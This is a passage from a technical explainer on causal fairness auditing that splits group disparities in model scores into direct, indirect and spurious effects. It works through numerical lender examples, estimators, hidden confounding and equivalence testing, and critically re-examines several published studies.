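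The repaired lender still has a gap of 0.12 from age. Its managers want equal averages, so an engineer subtracts 0.12 from the score of every member of x1. The total gap is now zero, but S is still +0.12, because age counts as much as before, and D is now −0.12. Two applicants with the same age and the same kind of job get different scores if they belong to different groups. *Fair Clustering* (2023) makes the same argument about clustering people. If race has no influence on people's browsing preferences but a spurious effect links race to the clusters, forcing the total gap for each cluster to zero creates a direct effect of race that offsets the spurious one.

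The result would be different if the engineer could not use group membership. After the repair, stable jobs are equally common in both groups, so age is the only input that still differs between them. A formula that simply adds points for jobs and age can close the gap only by giving age no weight, which makes S zero. The same rule about averages can therefore remove a spurious effect or hide it, depending on whether the model has access to X.

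Plečko and Bareinboim prove a general result about such rules, the Fair Prediction Theorem. They consider causal models that fit the standard fairness model, where X is binary and every equation except the one for X is linear. They draw each coefficient uniformly at random between −1 and 1. For each model, they take the linear predictor of Y from X, Z and W that has the smallest mean squared error among those with TV = 0. They prove that, with probability one, at least one of this predictor's direct, indirect and spurious effects is nonzero.

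The proof is mostly geometry. Write a for the list of true coefficients on X, Z and W, and ã for the predictor's coefficients. Let c be the list of differences between the groups' averages on each variable, and let Σ be the matrix of average products of the variables. The best predictor solves

$$\min_{\tilde a}\ (a - \tilde a)^T \Sigma\, (a - \tilde a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad c^T \tilde a = 0$$

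and its coefficients are

$$\hat a = a - \frac{c^T a}{c^T \Sigma^{-1} c}\, \Sigma^{-1} c$$

The constraint is a single equation, and it fixes only the sum of the direct, indirect and spurious effects, because the vector c is the sum of a part for each. The direct effect is also zero only if the first entry of â, the coefficient on X, is zero. This condition is a polynomial equation in the coefficients of the causal model, and randomly drawn coefficients almost never satisfy it.

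"Almost never exactly zero" is a weak statement, since few measured quantities are exactly zero. The second part of the theorem is about size. For any number of confounders and mediators, there is a threshold ε such that all three effects are below ε in at most a quarter of the random models. However, ε depends on constants that Plečko and Bareinboim say they cannot analyse further, so it could be tiny. They instead simulate models with five confounders and five mediators. The proof also shows only that the direct effect is rarely small, so it doesn't establish how much spurious effect is left. Finally, the theorem is about models drawn at random from a uniform distribution, and real lenders' models don't arise that way.

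The sizes are easy to work out in a slightly different setting. Plečko and Bareinboim's predictor has no constant term. Suppose we give it one and let f* be the best predictor without the fairness rule. The gap in average predictions of any predictor f is

$$TV(f) = E[f \cdot g(X)], \qquad g(x_1) = \frac{1}{P(x_1)}, \quad g(x_0) = -\frac{1}{P(x_0)}$$

Minimising squared error means finding the predictor closest to f* for which this is zero. The function g depends only on X, so the predictor can contain it, and the closest solution is f* minus a multiple of g:

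$$\hat f = f^* - TV(f^*)\,P(x_0)\,P(x_1)\,g(X)$$

This adds one constant to every prediction in group x0 and another to every prediction in x1. Shifting a group by a constant changes neither I nor S, as you can check from their formulas. The correction changes only D, which becomes −(I + S), so in this setting the rule leaves the spurious effect unchanged. If the lender's groups are equally large, the formula lowers every score in x1 by 0.06 and raises every score in x0 by the same amount, which closes the gap of 0.12 but leaves S at +0.12.

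### Three methods on the COMPAS data

Plečko and Bareinboim also used the COMPAS data to test methods that people apply in practice. In their analysis of the data, with non-white people as x1, the indirect contribution was about +5.3 points and the spurious contribution about +4.3 points, so both raised the rate at which non-white people were labelled high-risk. A method that gets the total close to zero must shrink or offset these contributions.

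They trained a random forest without any fairness rule as a baseline, and compared it with three methods designed to bring TV to zero:

- Reweighing gives the training records weights that make race and reoffending independent in the weighted data. They then fitted a logistic regression.
- Reductions add the fairness rule to the training problem itself, here also with logistic regression.
- Reject-option classification leaves a trained random forest alone and chooses a separate cut-off for each group.

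All three methods substantially reduced the total gap, but none brought all three effects (direct, indirect and spurious) to zero. This is expected for reject-option classification, which leaves the forest's estimated probabilities unchanged but can give two people with the same probability different labels because of their race. That difference is a direct effect by construction.

The theorem applies only to linear predictors with squared error, which none of these methods are, so the test is separate evidence that the problem extends beyond that case. However, the test uses only one dataset, so we can't tell from it how often such methods leave a spurious effect as large as the one they started with. The baseline is also a random forest, while two of the three methods use logistic regression, so part of any difference between them may come from the type of model.

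### Cancellation in audits

In *PopResume*, Yu, Park and Moon (2026) looked for cancellation in AI systems that screen job applicants. They used US population statistics to build 60,884 synthetic résumés for five occupations, so that traits such as age, education and experience were correlated roughly as they are in the population. Language models and models that can also read images scored each résumé from 0 to 100 for a given job. The audit had 120 cases, each a combination of model, occupation, résumé format and protected attribute (gender or race).

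In 6 of the 120 cases, the direct and indirect effects were both statistically significant and had opposite signs, while the total effect was not significant. An auditor who looked only at the total effect would have cleared all six. In 53 cases, Yu and colleagues found one significant effect through qualifications and another through names and addresses. These two effects could also offset each other within the indirect effect, but the researchers don't report how often that happened.

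They say that relying on the total effect is equivalent to relying on a comparison of group outcomes. That is true only if S is zero, because the total effect leaves out any gap that comes from a confounder such as age. Their audit therefore shows that direct and indirect effects sometimes cancel in current screening systems, but it didn't measure spurious effects.

The survival analysis of intensive-care patients mentioned earlier also found a cancellation, but in patient outcomes rather than in the scores of a repaired model. So cancellation occurs outside textbook examples, but neither study shows how common it is among causally adjusted models.

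### Two traits that offset each other

So far, something other than background traits has offset S. But even when D and I are zero for every applicant, a total of zero can hide substantial spurious effects that cancel out within S.

Consider a second lender, which computes

$$Y = 0.4 + 0.2Z_1 + 0.2Z_2$$

where Z1 is 1 for applicants over 40 and Z2 is 1 for those who grew up in the lender's home region. X influences neither trait, and the two traits are independent within each group. In x0, 30% of applicants are over 40 and 60% are from the region. In x1, the shares are 70% and 20%. The two traits contribute

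$$0.2 \times (0.7 - 0.3) = +0.08 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.2 \times (0.2 - 0.6) = -0.08$$

so S = 0 and TV = 0. Both groups average 0.58. Splitting the applicants by one trait at a time gives a different impression:

| Mean score | Group x0 | Group x1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| From elsewhere (Z2 = 0) | 0.46 | 0.54 | +0.08 |
| From the region (Z2 = 1) | 0.66 | 0.74 | +0.08 |
| Aged 40 or under (Z1 = 0) | 0.52 | 0.44 | −0.08 |
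| Over 40 (Z1 = 1) | 0.72 | 0.64 | −0.08 |

Members of x1 score higher than other people from the same place because they are older, but lower than other people of similar age because fewer of them are from the region. Two applicants who match on both traits get the same score regardless of group, so this lender is counterfactually fair.

Perhaps nothing is wrong if the lender is entitled to use both traits. But if it is entitled to use age and has no good reason to consider where people grew up, x1 loses 0.08 through a trait that should not count, and the total gap does not show this. If the lender drops the region from its formula, the total gap rises from zero to 0.08, and if it drops age instead, the gap becomes −0.08. The two effects can also stop cancelling when the lender moves to a new population in which the groups' ages or origins differ by other amounts.

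If no background trait connects X to Y, the spurious effect S must be zero, so a non-zero S is evidence of such a connection. But S can also be zero when several such connections cancel. In this example, X has no effect on anyone's score, yet two background traits connect group to score. Berarducci and colleagues' reading of a zero spurious effect, that the relation between X and Y is purely causal, is therefore too strong.

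As with the first lender, approval rates can differ more between the groups than average scores do. If the second lender approves only applicants with the top score of 0.8, it approves 18% of x0 and 14% of x1. If it approves everyone who scores at least 0.6, it approves 72% of x0 and 76% of x1. An auditor who cares about approvals should compute TV and S for the approvals as well as the scores.

A single trait with more than two levels can hide a spurious effect behind a total of zero. Suppose a lender scores people on age alone and gives 0.4 to the young, 0.6 to the middle-aged and 0.8 to the old. These age groups make up 20%, 60% and 20% of x0, and 40%, 20% and 40% of x1. The average score is 0.6 in both x0 and x1, so S is zero for the scores. If the lender approves only applicants who score 0.8, it approves 20% of x0 and 40% of x1, and the whole 20-point difference is spurious.

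To find offsets between traits, an analyst has to split S itself. *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* notes that causal inference had many tools for splitting causal effects but almost none for splitting spurious ones. It gives a method that doesn't depend on the shape of the equations, for models with and without hidden common causes, and states when the parts can be computed from ordinary data. In the second lender's case, the split is easy because the score is a sum and the traits are independent within each group. If the score depended on a combination of traits, such as being both over 40 and from the region, part of S would belong to the two traits jointly, and the analyst would have to decide how to assign it.

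## Estimating the spurious effect from data

The lenders' numbers came from known formulas, but an auditor usually has only a table of records. Plečko and Bareinboim give a procedure for this situation, which they call the Fairness Cookbook, and an R package called faircause that carries it out. In outline, the auditor should:

1. Sort the variables into X, Z, W and Y.
2. Ask whether any of these boxes share a hidden common cause, apart from whatever links X with Z.
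3. Estimate the total gap and its parts D, I and S, with a 95% confidence interval for each part.
4. Test each part. An interval that excludes zero is evidence that the part exists.

The intervals come from the bootstrap. The program draws a new dataset from the records with replacement and repeats the estimate, including any model fitting. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the estimates form the interval.

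The cookbook ties these tests to two legal doctrines. A nonzero D is evidence of disparate treatment, which means using the protected attribute itself. A nonzero I or S is evidence of disparate impact, which means that a seemingly neutral practice harms one group. If the analyst has already accepted the confounders as a business necessity, the cookbook skips the test of S. Estimating S is still worthwhile, because without it nobody can check that the parts add up to the total.

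If the overall test of D or I finds no effect, the next step in the cookbook is to repeat it at each background z. Opposite effects can cancel in the overall test, as they did at the startup that favoured younger men and older women. The cookbook has no such test for S, because people with the same background have no spurious gap between them.

The walk from x0 to x1 switched the direct arrow first and the path through W second. Reversing the order can change D and I, so the cookbook also averages each over both orders. S is the same in either order.

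### Hidden common causes

Plečko and Bareinboim work out what an analyst can still estimate if two boxes share a hidden cause:

| Hidden common cause of | Can we estimate S? | Can we estimate D and I? |
|---|---|---|
| W and Y | Yes, with the usual formula | Only if splitting up W helps |
| Z and Y | Only if splitting up Z helps | Only if splitting up Z helps |
| X and W | Only if splitting up W helps | Only if splitting up W helps |
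| Z and W | Only if splitting up Z and W helps | Only if splitting up Z and W helps |
| X and Y | No | No |

"Splitting up" a box means drawing separate arrows for each of its variables. This sometimes helps because the hidden cause may affect only some of the variables.

We can still estimate S when a hidden cause affects both W and Y, because the formula for S averages over the mediators and doesn't require their effect on the outcome. For example, if unmeasured ambition makes people more likely both to hold a stable job and to repay, we can still estimate S reliably, though not D or I.

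A hidden cause of Z and Y also biases the estimate, though the reason is less obvious. Suppose Z is the neighbourhood where someone grew up, which is associated with X, and parents' unmeasured wealth affects both the neighbourhood and the outcome. If few members of x1 grow up in expensive neighbourhoods, those who do probably had unusually wealthy parents. An analyst who compares people from the same neighbourhood is then comparing people whose parents differ in wealth.

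Hidden variables can influence a model's score only through the model's inputs. An auditor whose records contain every input therefore doesn't need to worry about hidden causes of Y, but hidden causes that W shares with X or Z are still a concern.

### Three estimators

The hard part of S is a quantity that nobody observes, the average outcome if everyone's X were x1. This average is a blend of what members of x1 actually get and what members of x0 would have got, so

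$$E(Y_{x_1}) = P(x_1)\,E(Y \mid x_1) + P(x_0)\,E(Y_{x_1} \mid x_0)$$

and, after rearranging,

$$S = \frac{E(Y \mid x_1) - E(Y_{x_1})}{P(x_0)}$$

Both E(Y | x1) and P(x0) are simple averages. That leaves E(Y_{x1}), and there are three common ways to estimate it.

This example returns to the original lender, with 1,000 applicants, 500 from each group. In x1, 150 applicants are aged 40 or under and average 0.36, and 350 are over 40 and average 0.66. The average for all of x1 is 0.57. Across both groups, 500 applicants are 40 or under and 500 are over 40.

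The plug-in estimator fits an outcome model that predicts Y from Z among members of x1, uses it to predict a score for each of the 1,000 applicants, and averages the predictions. This gives (500 × 0.36 + 500 × 0.66)/1,000 = 0.51, so S = (0.57 − 0.51)/0.5 = 0.12. The model has to be accurate for every background, including those that are common in x0 but rare in x1. The tool by Berarducci and colleagues uses plug-in formulas with probabilities learned from the dataset. Estimating probabilities by counting cases works when there are only a few categories, but with more traits, many combinations will contain few people or none.

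The weighting estimator instead uses a model of group membership, which gives the probability p(z) that someone with background z belongs to x1. Here p(z) is 0.3 for younger applicants and 0.7 for older ones. The estimator counts each member of x1 as 1/p(z) people. The 150 younger members count as 500 and the 350 older ones also count as 500, which again gives 0.51. The membership model has to be right, and p(z) must not be close to zero. If p(z) is 0.01, one person counts as a hundred, and the estimate depends heavily on that person's score.

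The one-step estimator, also called doubly robust, combines both models. It starts from the plug-in prediction and corrects it with the weighted prediction errors:

$$\hat E(Y_{x_1}) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\hat\mu(Z_i) + \frac{1\{X_i = x_1\}}{\hat p(Z_i)}\,\bigl(Y_i - \hat\mu(Z_i)\bigr)\right]$$

Here μ̂ is the outcome model for x1, and 1{X_i = x1} is 1 for members of x1 and 0 for everyone else.

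If the outcome model ignores age and predicts 0.57 for everyone, the plug-in estimate of S is zero. But younger members of x1 score 0.21 below this prediction and older ones 0.09 above it. After weighting, each age group counts as 500 people, so the correction is (−0.21 × 500 + 0.09 × 500)/1,000 = −0.06. The corrected average is 0.51, and S is 0.12 again. If instead the outcome model is right and the membership model wrongly gives everyone a probability of 0.5, the prediction errors average zero in each age group, so the correction is zero whatever the weights. Only one of the two models has to be right for the estimate to approach the true value as the data grow.

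Recent work adds cross-fitting. Ghassami (2026), in *Model-Robust Direct Effect Under Confounder-Mediator Ambiguity*, gives the steps for an estimator of this kind, which contrasts two such averages:

1. Split the records at random into several parts, or folds.
2. For each fold, fit both models on the other folds only.
3. Compute the term in square brackets for each person in the held-out fold.
4. Average the terms over everyone.

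Each person's predictions come from models trained only on other people, so an analyst can use flexible machine-learning methods with less risk that overfitting distorts the result. The analyst can also compute a standard error for the average from the spread of the individual terms.

A trustworthy confidence interval requires both models, not just one, to improve as the data grow, and the product of their errors to shrink faster than 1/√n. With 10,000 records, 1/√n is 0.01. If each model is off by about 0.05, the product is 0.0025, whereas a plug-in estimate could be off by the full 0.05. In Ghassami's simulations, with 500 or 2,000 records per dataset, the bias never exceeded 0.003, and the 95% intervals contained the true value 94.6% to 96.2% of the time. These conditions were favourable, however, because the outcome model was correct in every simulation.

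None of the three estimators can make up for a lack of overlap like the one at the accountancy startup, where every woman was younger than every man.

Estimating D and I also requires estimating the outcome that members of x0 would have if X were changed but W kept its value. One established estimator needs the probability of each combination of mediators, which is hard to estimate when there are many mediators. The faircause package avoids this by modelling group membership from Z and W. Estimating S does not require a model of the mediators.

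### The Census pay gap

Plečko and Bareinboim apply the cookbook to 2018 US Census data on government employees. Men earned about $14,000 a year more than women. With men as x1, the analysis puts age, race and nationality in Z, and family status, education and details of the job in W. The estimates are:

- D = $9,980 ± $1,049
- I = $5,126 ± $778
- S = $1,675 ± $955 in size

The paper reports a backward spurious effect of −$1,675, which its formula subtracts. That would make S positive, and the parts would add up to 9,980 + 5,126 + 1,675 = $16,781, almost $2,800 more than the gap. If S is −$1,675, the parts add up to $13,431, which is $569 less than the gap. S is almost certainly negative, because the gap is a rounded figure and $569 is smaller than the margin of error on any one of the parts.

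A negative S means that background slightly favours women here. If everyone were paid as men are, the women in the data would earn about $1,675 more than the men because of their age, race and nationality. The raw gap is therefore slightly smaller than the direct and indirect parts combined, which total $15,106. The interval for S, −$2,630 to −$720, excludes zero. The analyst in the example judges pay differences due to these traits non-discriminatory and does not test S.

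### ADHD and school grades

*Causal Fairness Analysis of ADHD Status and High School STEM Outcomes* applies the same decomposition with a cross-fitted, doubly robust estimator. It uses data from a national survey that followed US pupils from ninth grade. The sample for science and mathematics grades contained 14,600 pupils, 1,570 of them with an ADHD diagnosis. Z contained race, sex, family income and status, and pupils' ninth-grade answers about how strongly they identified with science and how far they expected to go in education. W contained eleventh-grade mathematics courses and science club membership.

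Pupils with ADHD had grades 0.670 standard deviations lower than other pupils. The direct effect was D = −0.424, the indirect effect I = −0.102 and the spurious effect S = −0.144, so about a fifth of the gap was spurious. (This paper's general formula also subtracts the indirect and spurious effects, but the printed values give the total only when added.) The reported standard deviation of the estimate of S is 0.024, which gives a 95% interval of about −0.19 to −0.10.

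The study also measured how strongly pupils identified with science in eleventh grade. The gap on this measure was only −0.068, and S accounted for 59% of it. But none of the gap's three parts was statistically distinguishable from zero, so the 59% means little.

The study checked for poor overlap by dropping pupils whose background made a diagnosis very likely or very unlikely, then repeating the analysis with increasingly strict cut-offs. The estimates for grades moved by less than 0.05. A shift of 0.05 would be small next to the total gap, but it would be a third of S.

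### Traits in the wrong box

All of these estimates depend on the sorting in step 1. Suppose an auditor of the original lender puts stable jobs in Z along with age. No mediators are left, so I is zero by construction. The formula for S now compares the groups' jobs as well as their ages, and gives −0.12 + 0.12 = 0. The auditor would report that D, I and S are all zero, when I is −0.12 and S is +0.12.

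In general, if an analyst puts every mediator in Z, the formula for S gives S + I. If they put only some mediators there, it gives S plus the effects through those mediators. If they instead put every confounder in W, the formula gives zero for S, and the estimate of I includes the spurious effect. The parts add up to the total in every case, so the check on the Census figures would not catch these mistakes.

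The ADHD study may have this problem. It assumes that ADHD does not influence pupils' ninth-grade expectations. But ADHD usually begins well before ninth grade, and the study lists low expectations among the things that hold back pupils with cognitive disabilities. Of the pupils with ADHD, 17.6% expected to end their education with a high-school diploma, against 9.8% of the others. If ADHD caused part of that difference, then part of the −0.144 is an effect of ADHD. The "relationship" variable in the Adult census data is a more extreme case.

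Sometimes nobody knows whether a trait is a confounder or a mediator. Ghassami's example is kidney function in studies of PFAS, a family of industrial chemicals. Poorly functioning kidneys clear PFAS from the blood more slowly, but PFAS may also harm the kidneys. Ghassami proves that no single formula gives both the average total effect if the trait is a confounder and the population-wide direct effect if it is a mediator, because the same data can arise either way. In a simulation where the trait was a confounder, the formula for mediators gave about 1.08 instead of 1.25. The two formulas agreed when the effect of the exposure did not depend on the trait. In survey data on 4,287 adults, an estimate that has a causal meaning in both cases put the effect of high PFAS levels on uric acid at 0.25 mg/dL, while the mediation formula gave 0.10.

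D, as defined for the total gap, doesn't have this problem because it averages over the traits that members of x0 actually have, whichever box those traits are in. The doubt is about how to divide the effect between I and S. An auditor who can't settle this can compute S both ways and report both values.

### Confounders that nobody measured

The formula still produces an estimate when a confounder is missing from the data, but the estimate can be wrong. For example, D, I and S are all zero for the lender that scores people on age and home region. If the records lack the region, the auditor will find that members of x1 score 0.08 lower than other people of similar age, and will wrongly conclude that D is −0.08 and S is +0.08. Collecting more records without the region will not correct the error.

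An analyst who suspects a missing confounder can instead look for the range of S values compatible with the data. In *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, a program first searches for causal diagrams that fit the data, and the researchers discard those that contradict what they know. The program then samples thousands of causal models that reproduce the data, including models with hidden common causes, and computes S in each. To make this possible, it gives each hidden variable a limited number of values, which the paper proves is enough. The program reports the range that contains 95% of the results. In a simulation with 50,000 records, the ranges for the direct, indirect and spurious effects all contained the true values.

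The paper then applies the method to COMPAS, where the outcome is a score above 5 out of 10. It sets everyone's X to x0 rather than x1.

| Protected attribute (x1 against x0) | 95% interval for the spurious effect | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Race (African-American against others) | +0.235 to +0.277 | 4 points |
| Age (over 30 against under 30) | −0.261 to +0.316 | 58 points |
| Sex (men against women) | −0.128 to +0.152 | 28 points |

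(The paper's text gives 41.68 points as the width for age, which does not match these endpoints.)

The intervals for age and sex include both positive and negative values. The interval for race is narrow mainly because the diagram has no route from race to the score. D and I are then zero by assumption, so S must equal the total gap of 25 points, which can be computed directly from the data. Plečko and Bareinboim let race influence prior offences and attributed more of the COMPAS gap to the indirect route than to the spurious one. They grouped defendants differently, so the sizes of their effects are not comparable with these, but the choice of diagram clearly matters more than the interval's 4-point width suggests.

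Sensitivity analysis gives narrower ranges by limiting how strong a hidden confounder may be. Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel (2023), in *Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding*, set this limit with a number Γ ≥ 1. Roughly, among people with the same recorded background, a hidden trait may multiply or divide the odds of belonging to a group by at most Γ. If Γ is 1, there is no hidden confounding. They rewrite each effect as a sum of simpler terms that involve one intervention at a time, find the largest and smallest value of each term for a given Γ, and combine these into bounds on the direct, indirect and spurious effects. For a prediction model, they need bounds only on the mediators, because the model's formula gives the outcome.

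They report bounds for an ordinary model, trained without any fairness rule on synthetic data with a hidden confounder. The bounds were 0.06 to 0.14 for the direct effect, −0.25 to −0.14 for the indirect effect, and −0.02 to 0.01 for the spurious effect. The narrow range for the spurious effect is encouraging, but this dataset had only one binary confounder and one binary mediator. The bounds also contain the true effect only if Γ is large enough. Analysts cannot determine how large that is from the data, so they have to choose Γ from knowledge of the field or by comparison with the confounders they measured.

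The ADHD study calculates how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to reduce the estimated effect of ADHD on grades to zero. It would have to explain at least 14.19% of the remaining variation in both diagnosis and grades. Among the measured traits, sex was the most strongly associated with diagnosis, at 1.72%, and family income and status with grades, at 7.75%. The study does not present this as an analysis of S, but it also applies to S because the total gap is fixed, so any amount removed from D + I is added to S. A confounder strong enough to remove the whole estimated effect of ADHD would change S from −0.144 to −0.670.

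## What a high variance in the spurious effect means

Even when no confounder is missing, estimates of S scatter, and fairness papers sometimes report this scatter as a "high variance" of the spurious effect and blame the model for it. The phrase can mean any of these:

- The estimate is uncertain, because the auditor saw only a sample of people and another sample would have given another number.
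- The effect differs between kinds of people. Customers of one branch may face a large spurious gap while customers of another face none.
- The model is unstable, so retraining it on the same records produces a model with a different S.

### Uncertainty from a small sample

The repaired lender has an S of 0.12. If an auditor estimates S from 1,000 applicants, 500 from each group, the standard error (the standard deviation of the estimates over many repeated samples) is about 0.011. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way, from about 0.10 to 0.14. With only 100 applicants, it would run from 0.05 to 0.19. The lender's model is the same in both audits, so the wider interval is no reason to think better or worse of it.

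In *FairCauseSyn*, Nagesh, Wang and Rahmani (2025) drew a different conclusion from intervals like these. They used the records of 299 heart-failure patients in Pakistan. X was sex, Z was age, W contained nine traits such as diabetes, smoking and blood test results, and Y was death during follow-up. They had a language model write artificial patient records from prompts containing real examples, and refined the prompts until the records passed checks for fairness and resemblance to the real data. On each dataset, they then trained an ordinary random forest and a causally adjusted model based on fairadapt.

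Their results, with the signs converted to D, I and S, are below. Each entry is a mean ± a standard deviation.

| | TV | D | I | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes, real data | −0.0121 ± 0.0537 | −0.0477 ± 0.0026 | +0.0472 ± 0.0068 | −0.0116 ± 0.0556 |
| Outcomes, generated data | −0.0492 ± 0.0571 | −0.0429 ± 0.0043 | +0.0002 ± 0.0072 | −0.0064 ± 0.0580 |
| Ordinary model, real data | +0.0130 ± 0.0458 | +0.0060 ± 0.0022 | +0.0163 ± 0.0074 | −0.0093 ± 0.0477 |
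| Ordinary model, generated data | −0.0433 ± 0.0550 | −0.0287 ± 0.0037 | +0.0217 ± 0.0117 | −0.0363 ± 0.0552 |
| Adjusted model, real data | +0.0248 ± 0.0631 | −0.0070 ± 0.0016 | +0.0538 ± 0.0054 | −0.0219 ± 0.0637 |
| Adjusted model, generated data | +0.0003 ± 0.0568 | −0.0020 ± 0.0030 | −0.0076 ± 0.0108 | +0.0099 ± 0.0556 |

The adjusted model trained on generated data has a total gap of almost zero and small values of D and I, but S still has a deviation of 0.0556. Nagesh and colleagues took the large deviations of S as a sign that spurious influences persist and are hard to control. They concluded that "minimizing TV alone is insufficient" and that fairness also requires addressing the spurious effect.

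The number of patients explains the deviations just as well. The standard error of a difference between two groups' rates is

$$\sqrt{p(1-p)\left(\frac{1}{n_1} + \frac{1}{n_0}\right)}$$

where p is the overall rate and n1 and n0 are the group sizes. Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *Machine learning can predict survival of patients with heart failure*, give the counts for this dataset. Of 194 men, 62 died, and of 105 women, 34 died, which is about 32% of each. The formula gives √(0.32 × 0.68 × (1/194 + 1/105)) ≈ 0.057. All six deviations of S in the table lie between 0.048 and 0.064.

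(These counts put men's death rate 0.4 points below women's, while the table has a gap of 1.2 points. Preprocessing or averaging over random resamples could account for the difference, which is tiny next to a standard error of 5.7 points.)

The first row describes what happened to real patients, with no prediction model involved. S already has a deviation of 0.0556 there, so an unstable or badly repaired model can't be the cause.

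If the deviations are standard errors, the 95% interval for S in the last row is 0.0099 ± 0.109, or about −0.10 to +0.12. The results are therefore consistent with a spurious gap of 10 points or with none. All six estimates of S are within one standard error of zero. The total gap in the last row is about as uncertain, at 0.0003 ± 0.111, so the results don't show that the adjusted model brought it close to zero either.

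Minimising TV is insufficient, but the evidence for this in the table comes from the direct and indirect contributions, D and I. In the real outcomes, D is −0.0477 and I is +0.0472, so they cancel almost exactly. According to the paper's text, the indirect and spurious effects cancel, but one is four times the size of the other. The generated records reproduced D but lost I, so nothing offset D and the total gap grew to −0.0492.

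The adjusted model trained on real data also has an I of +0.0538, more than three times the ordinary model's value, although fairadapt should have removed this effect. Judging by the deviations the paper reports, this is the clearest failure of the repair, and it is unrelated to age.

Nagesh and colleagues also report that generated data reduced bias by 70%. That figure seems to refer to the adjusted model's direct effect, which shrank from −0.0070 to −0.0020, a change of half a percentage point.

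### Why D and I look so precise

According to the table, an audit of 299 patients can measure the direct effect to within a fraction of a point but can hardly measure the spurious effect. The paper follows Plečko and Bareinboim's method but doesn't name the software for this step or explain how it computed the deviations. In every row, the deviations of TV and S differ by less than 0.002. This would happen if the software estimated D and I and subtracted them from TV to get S. S would inherit the sampling error of TV, and the small deviations of D and I would add very little.

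In the real heart-failure outcomes, the deviation of S is 21 times that of D. Plečko and Bareinboim's faircause package doesn't usually produce such a lopsided result. Their *COMPAS Analysis* splits the racial gap in actual reoffending, with margins of ±1.8 points for D, ±0.8 for I and ±1.4 for S. Their *Census Dataset Analysis*, which uses 20,000 of the Census pay records, has margins of ±$443 for D, ±$342 for I and ±$435 for S.

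A rough calculation shows that these deviations can't all be correct standard errors. Chicco and Jurman report that the patients who died were 65.2 years old on average and the survivors 58.8, with an overall standard deviation of 11.9 years. If the risk of death rises linearly with age, these figures imply an increase of about one percentage point per year. S is then about 0.01 for each year of difference between the average ages of men and women. With 194 men and 105 women, that difference has a standard error of 11.9 × √(1/194 + 1/105) ≈ 1.4 years, so the standard error of S should be about 0.015, roughly a quarter of the reported figure.

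The sampling error of TV has to come from somewhere. If TV has a standard error of 0.057 and S contributes at most 0.015 of it, then D + I must have a standard error of at least 0.042. The reported deviations of D and I add up to only 0.0094. They probably leave out most of the uncertainty about who happened to be in the sample. (A faircause example called *Outcome Control* sets an option named nboot1 to 5. If that is the number of bootstrap rounds, some users may be relying on very few, but the example doesn't explain the option.)

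For a model's predictions, the estimate of D can be precise because D depends only on how much the model uses sex. The value of I depends on how the clinical traits of 105 women differ from those of 194 men, so its estimate can't be precise.

D and I also have a problem that more patients wouldn't solve. One of the nine mediators is the length of follow-up, which averaged 71 days for patients who died and 158 days for survivors, presumably because follow-up stopped at death. A consequence of the outcome can't be a mediator, so including it distorts the split between D and I. It shouldn't affect S, whose formula doesn't use the mediators.

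So the large deviations of S may be mostly an artefact of the method used to compute it. A direct estimate would have a 95% interval of about ±0.03 instead of ±0.11, which would still be too wide to detect the effect of a one-year age difference.

### Showing that a spurious effect is small

An auditor who finds that S is not statistically different from zero can't conclude from this that there is no spurious effect. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results*, call this inference one of the most widespread and problematic misinterpretations in science. A result can be non-significant because no meaningful effect exists or because the sample is too small, and an ordinary significance test doesn't distinguish these cases.

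An equivalence test can provide evidence that the spurious effect S is small. The auditor first chooses a tolerance δ, the smallest spurious gap that would matter. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends setting such bounds in advance, because an auditor who has seen the result could easily choose a tolerance that it meets. The null hypothesis is that the effect is too large, |S| ≥ δ, and the auditor needs enough evidence to reject it. The usual procedure runs two one-sided tests, one against S ≤ −δ and one against S ≥ δ. Both reject their null hypotheses at the 5% level exactly when the 90% confidence interval for S lies entirely between −δ and +δ.

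Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, build an audit of insurance prices on this idea. It has three possible verdicts:

- Pass, if the whole interval is inside the tolerance.
- Fail, if the whole interval is outside it.
- Insufficient information, if the interval crosses a boundary. This does not count as a pass, and the auditor should collect more data.

Their test is for price gaps between groups with similar risks, but the same rule works for S. With a tolerance of 5 points, the last row of the FairCauseSyn table gives a 90% interval of about −0.08 to +0.10, so the verdict is "insufficient information". No estimate with that standard error could have passed, because the interval would be 18 points wide and the tolerance band is only 10.

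How many people would be enough? For two equally large groups with a rate of 32%, a standard error of 0.01 requires

$$n = \frac{2p(1-p)}{0.01^2} = \frac{2 \times 0.32 \times 0.68}{0.0001} \approx 4{,}400$$

people in each group, about 29 times as many patients as the heart-failure dataset contains. With that standard error and a tolerance of 3 points, a model with no spurious effect at all would pass about 82% of the time.

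Huang and Hooker give a formula for planning an audit from a pilot study. If the pilot had n0 people and a standard error of σ, an audit with tolerance δ needs roughly

$$n \ge \frac{n_0\,\sigma^2\,(z_{1-\alpha} + z_{1-\beta})^2}{(\delta - |S|)^2}$$

people in total, where S is the auditor's guess at the true effect and the two z terms add up to about 2.49 for a 5% test with 80% power. Taking the FairCauseSyn result as the pilot, with a guess of 0.01 and a tolerance of 0.05, gives about 3,600 patients. The number grows quickly as the true effect approaches the tolerance.

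These numbers apply to TV, and to S when someone computes it by subtraction. If a direct estimate of S really has a standard error of about 0.015 with 299 patients, around 700 patients would bring it down to 0.01. We would still need the larger sample to show that D + I is small. Records generated by a language model can't replace the missing patients. A million of them would give a very narrow interval for the spurious effect in the model's output, but that effect may differ from the one among patients.

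An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the company that wants its model approved, whereas Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, put it on the accuser. Their null hypothesis is that a group's disparity is within the tolerance, and they certify a violation only if a lower confidence bound on the disparity exceeds that tolerance. This suits a regulator who is about to impose a penalty. For early warnings, where missing a problem is worse than a false alarm, they offer more sensitive tests that produce extra false alarms near the boundary. The adjusted heart-failure model would neither pass an equivalence test at 5 points nor give grounds for certifying a violation.

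### Effects that differ between kinds of people

Suppose the repaired lender has two branches of equal size, with both groups equally represented in each. In the northern branch, 70% of x1 and 30% of x0 are over 40, so S is +0.12. In the southern branch, these percentages are reversed, so S is −0.12. Across the company, half of each group is over 40 and S is zero. A larger sample would shrink the standard errors but not the 24-point difference between the branches.

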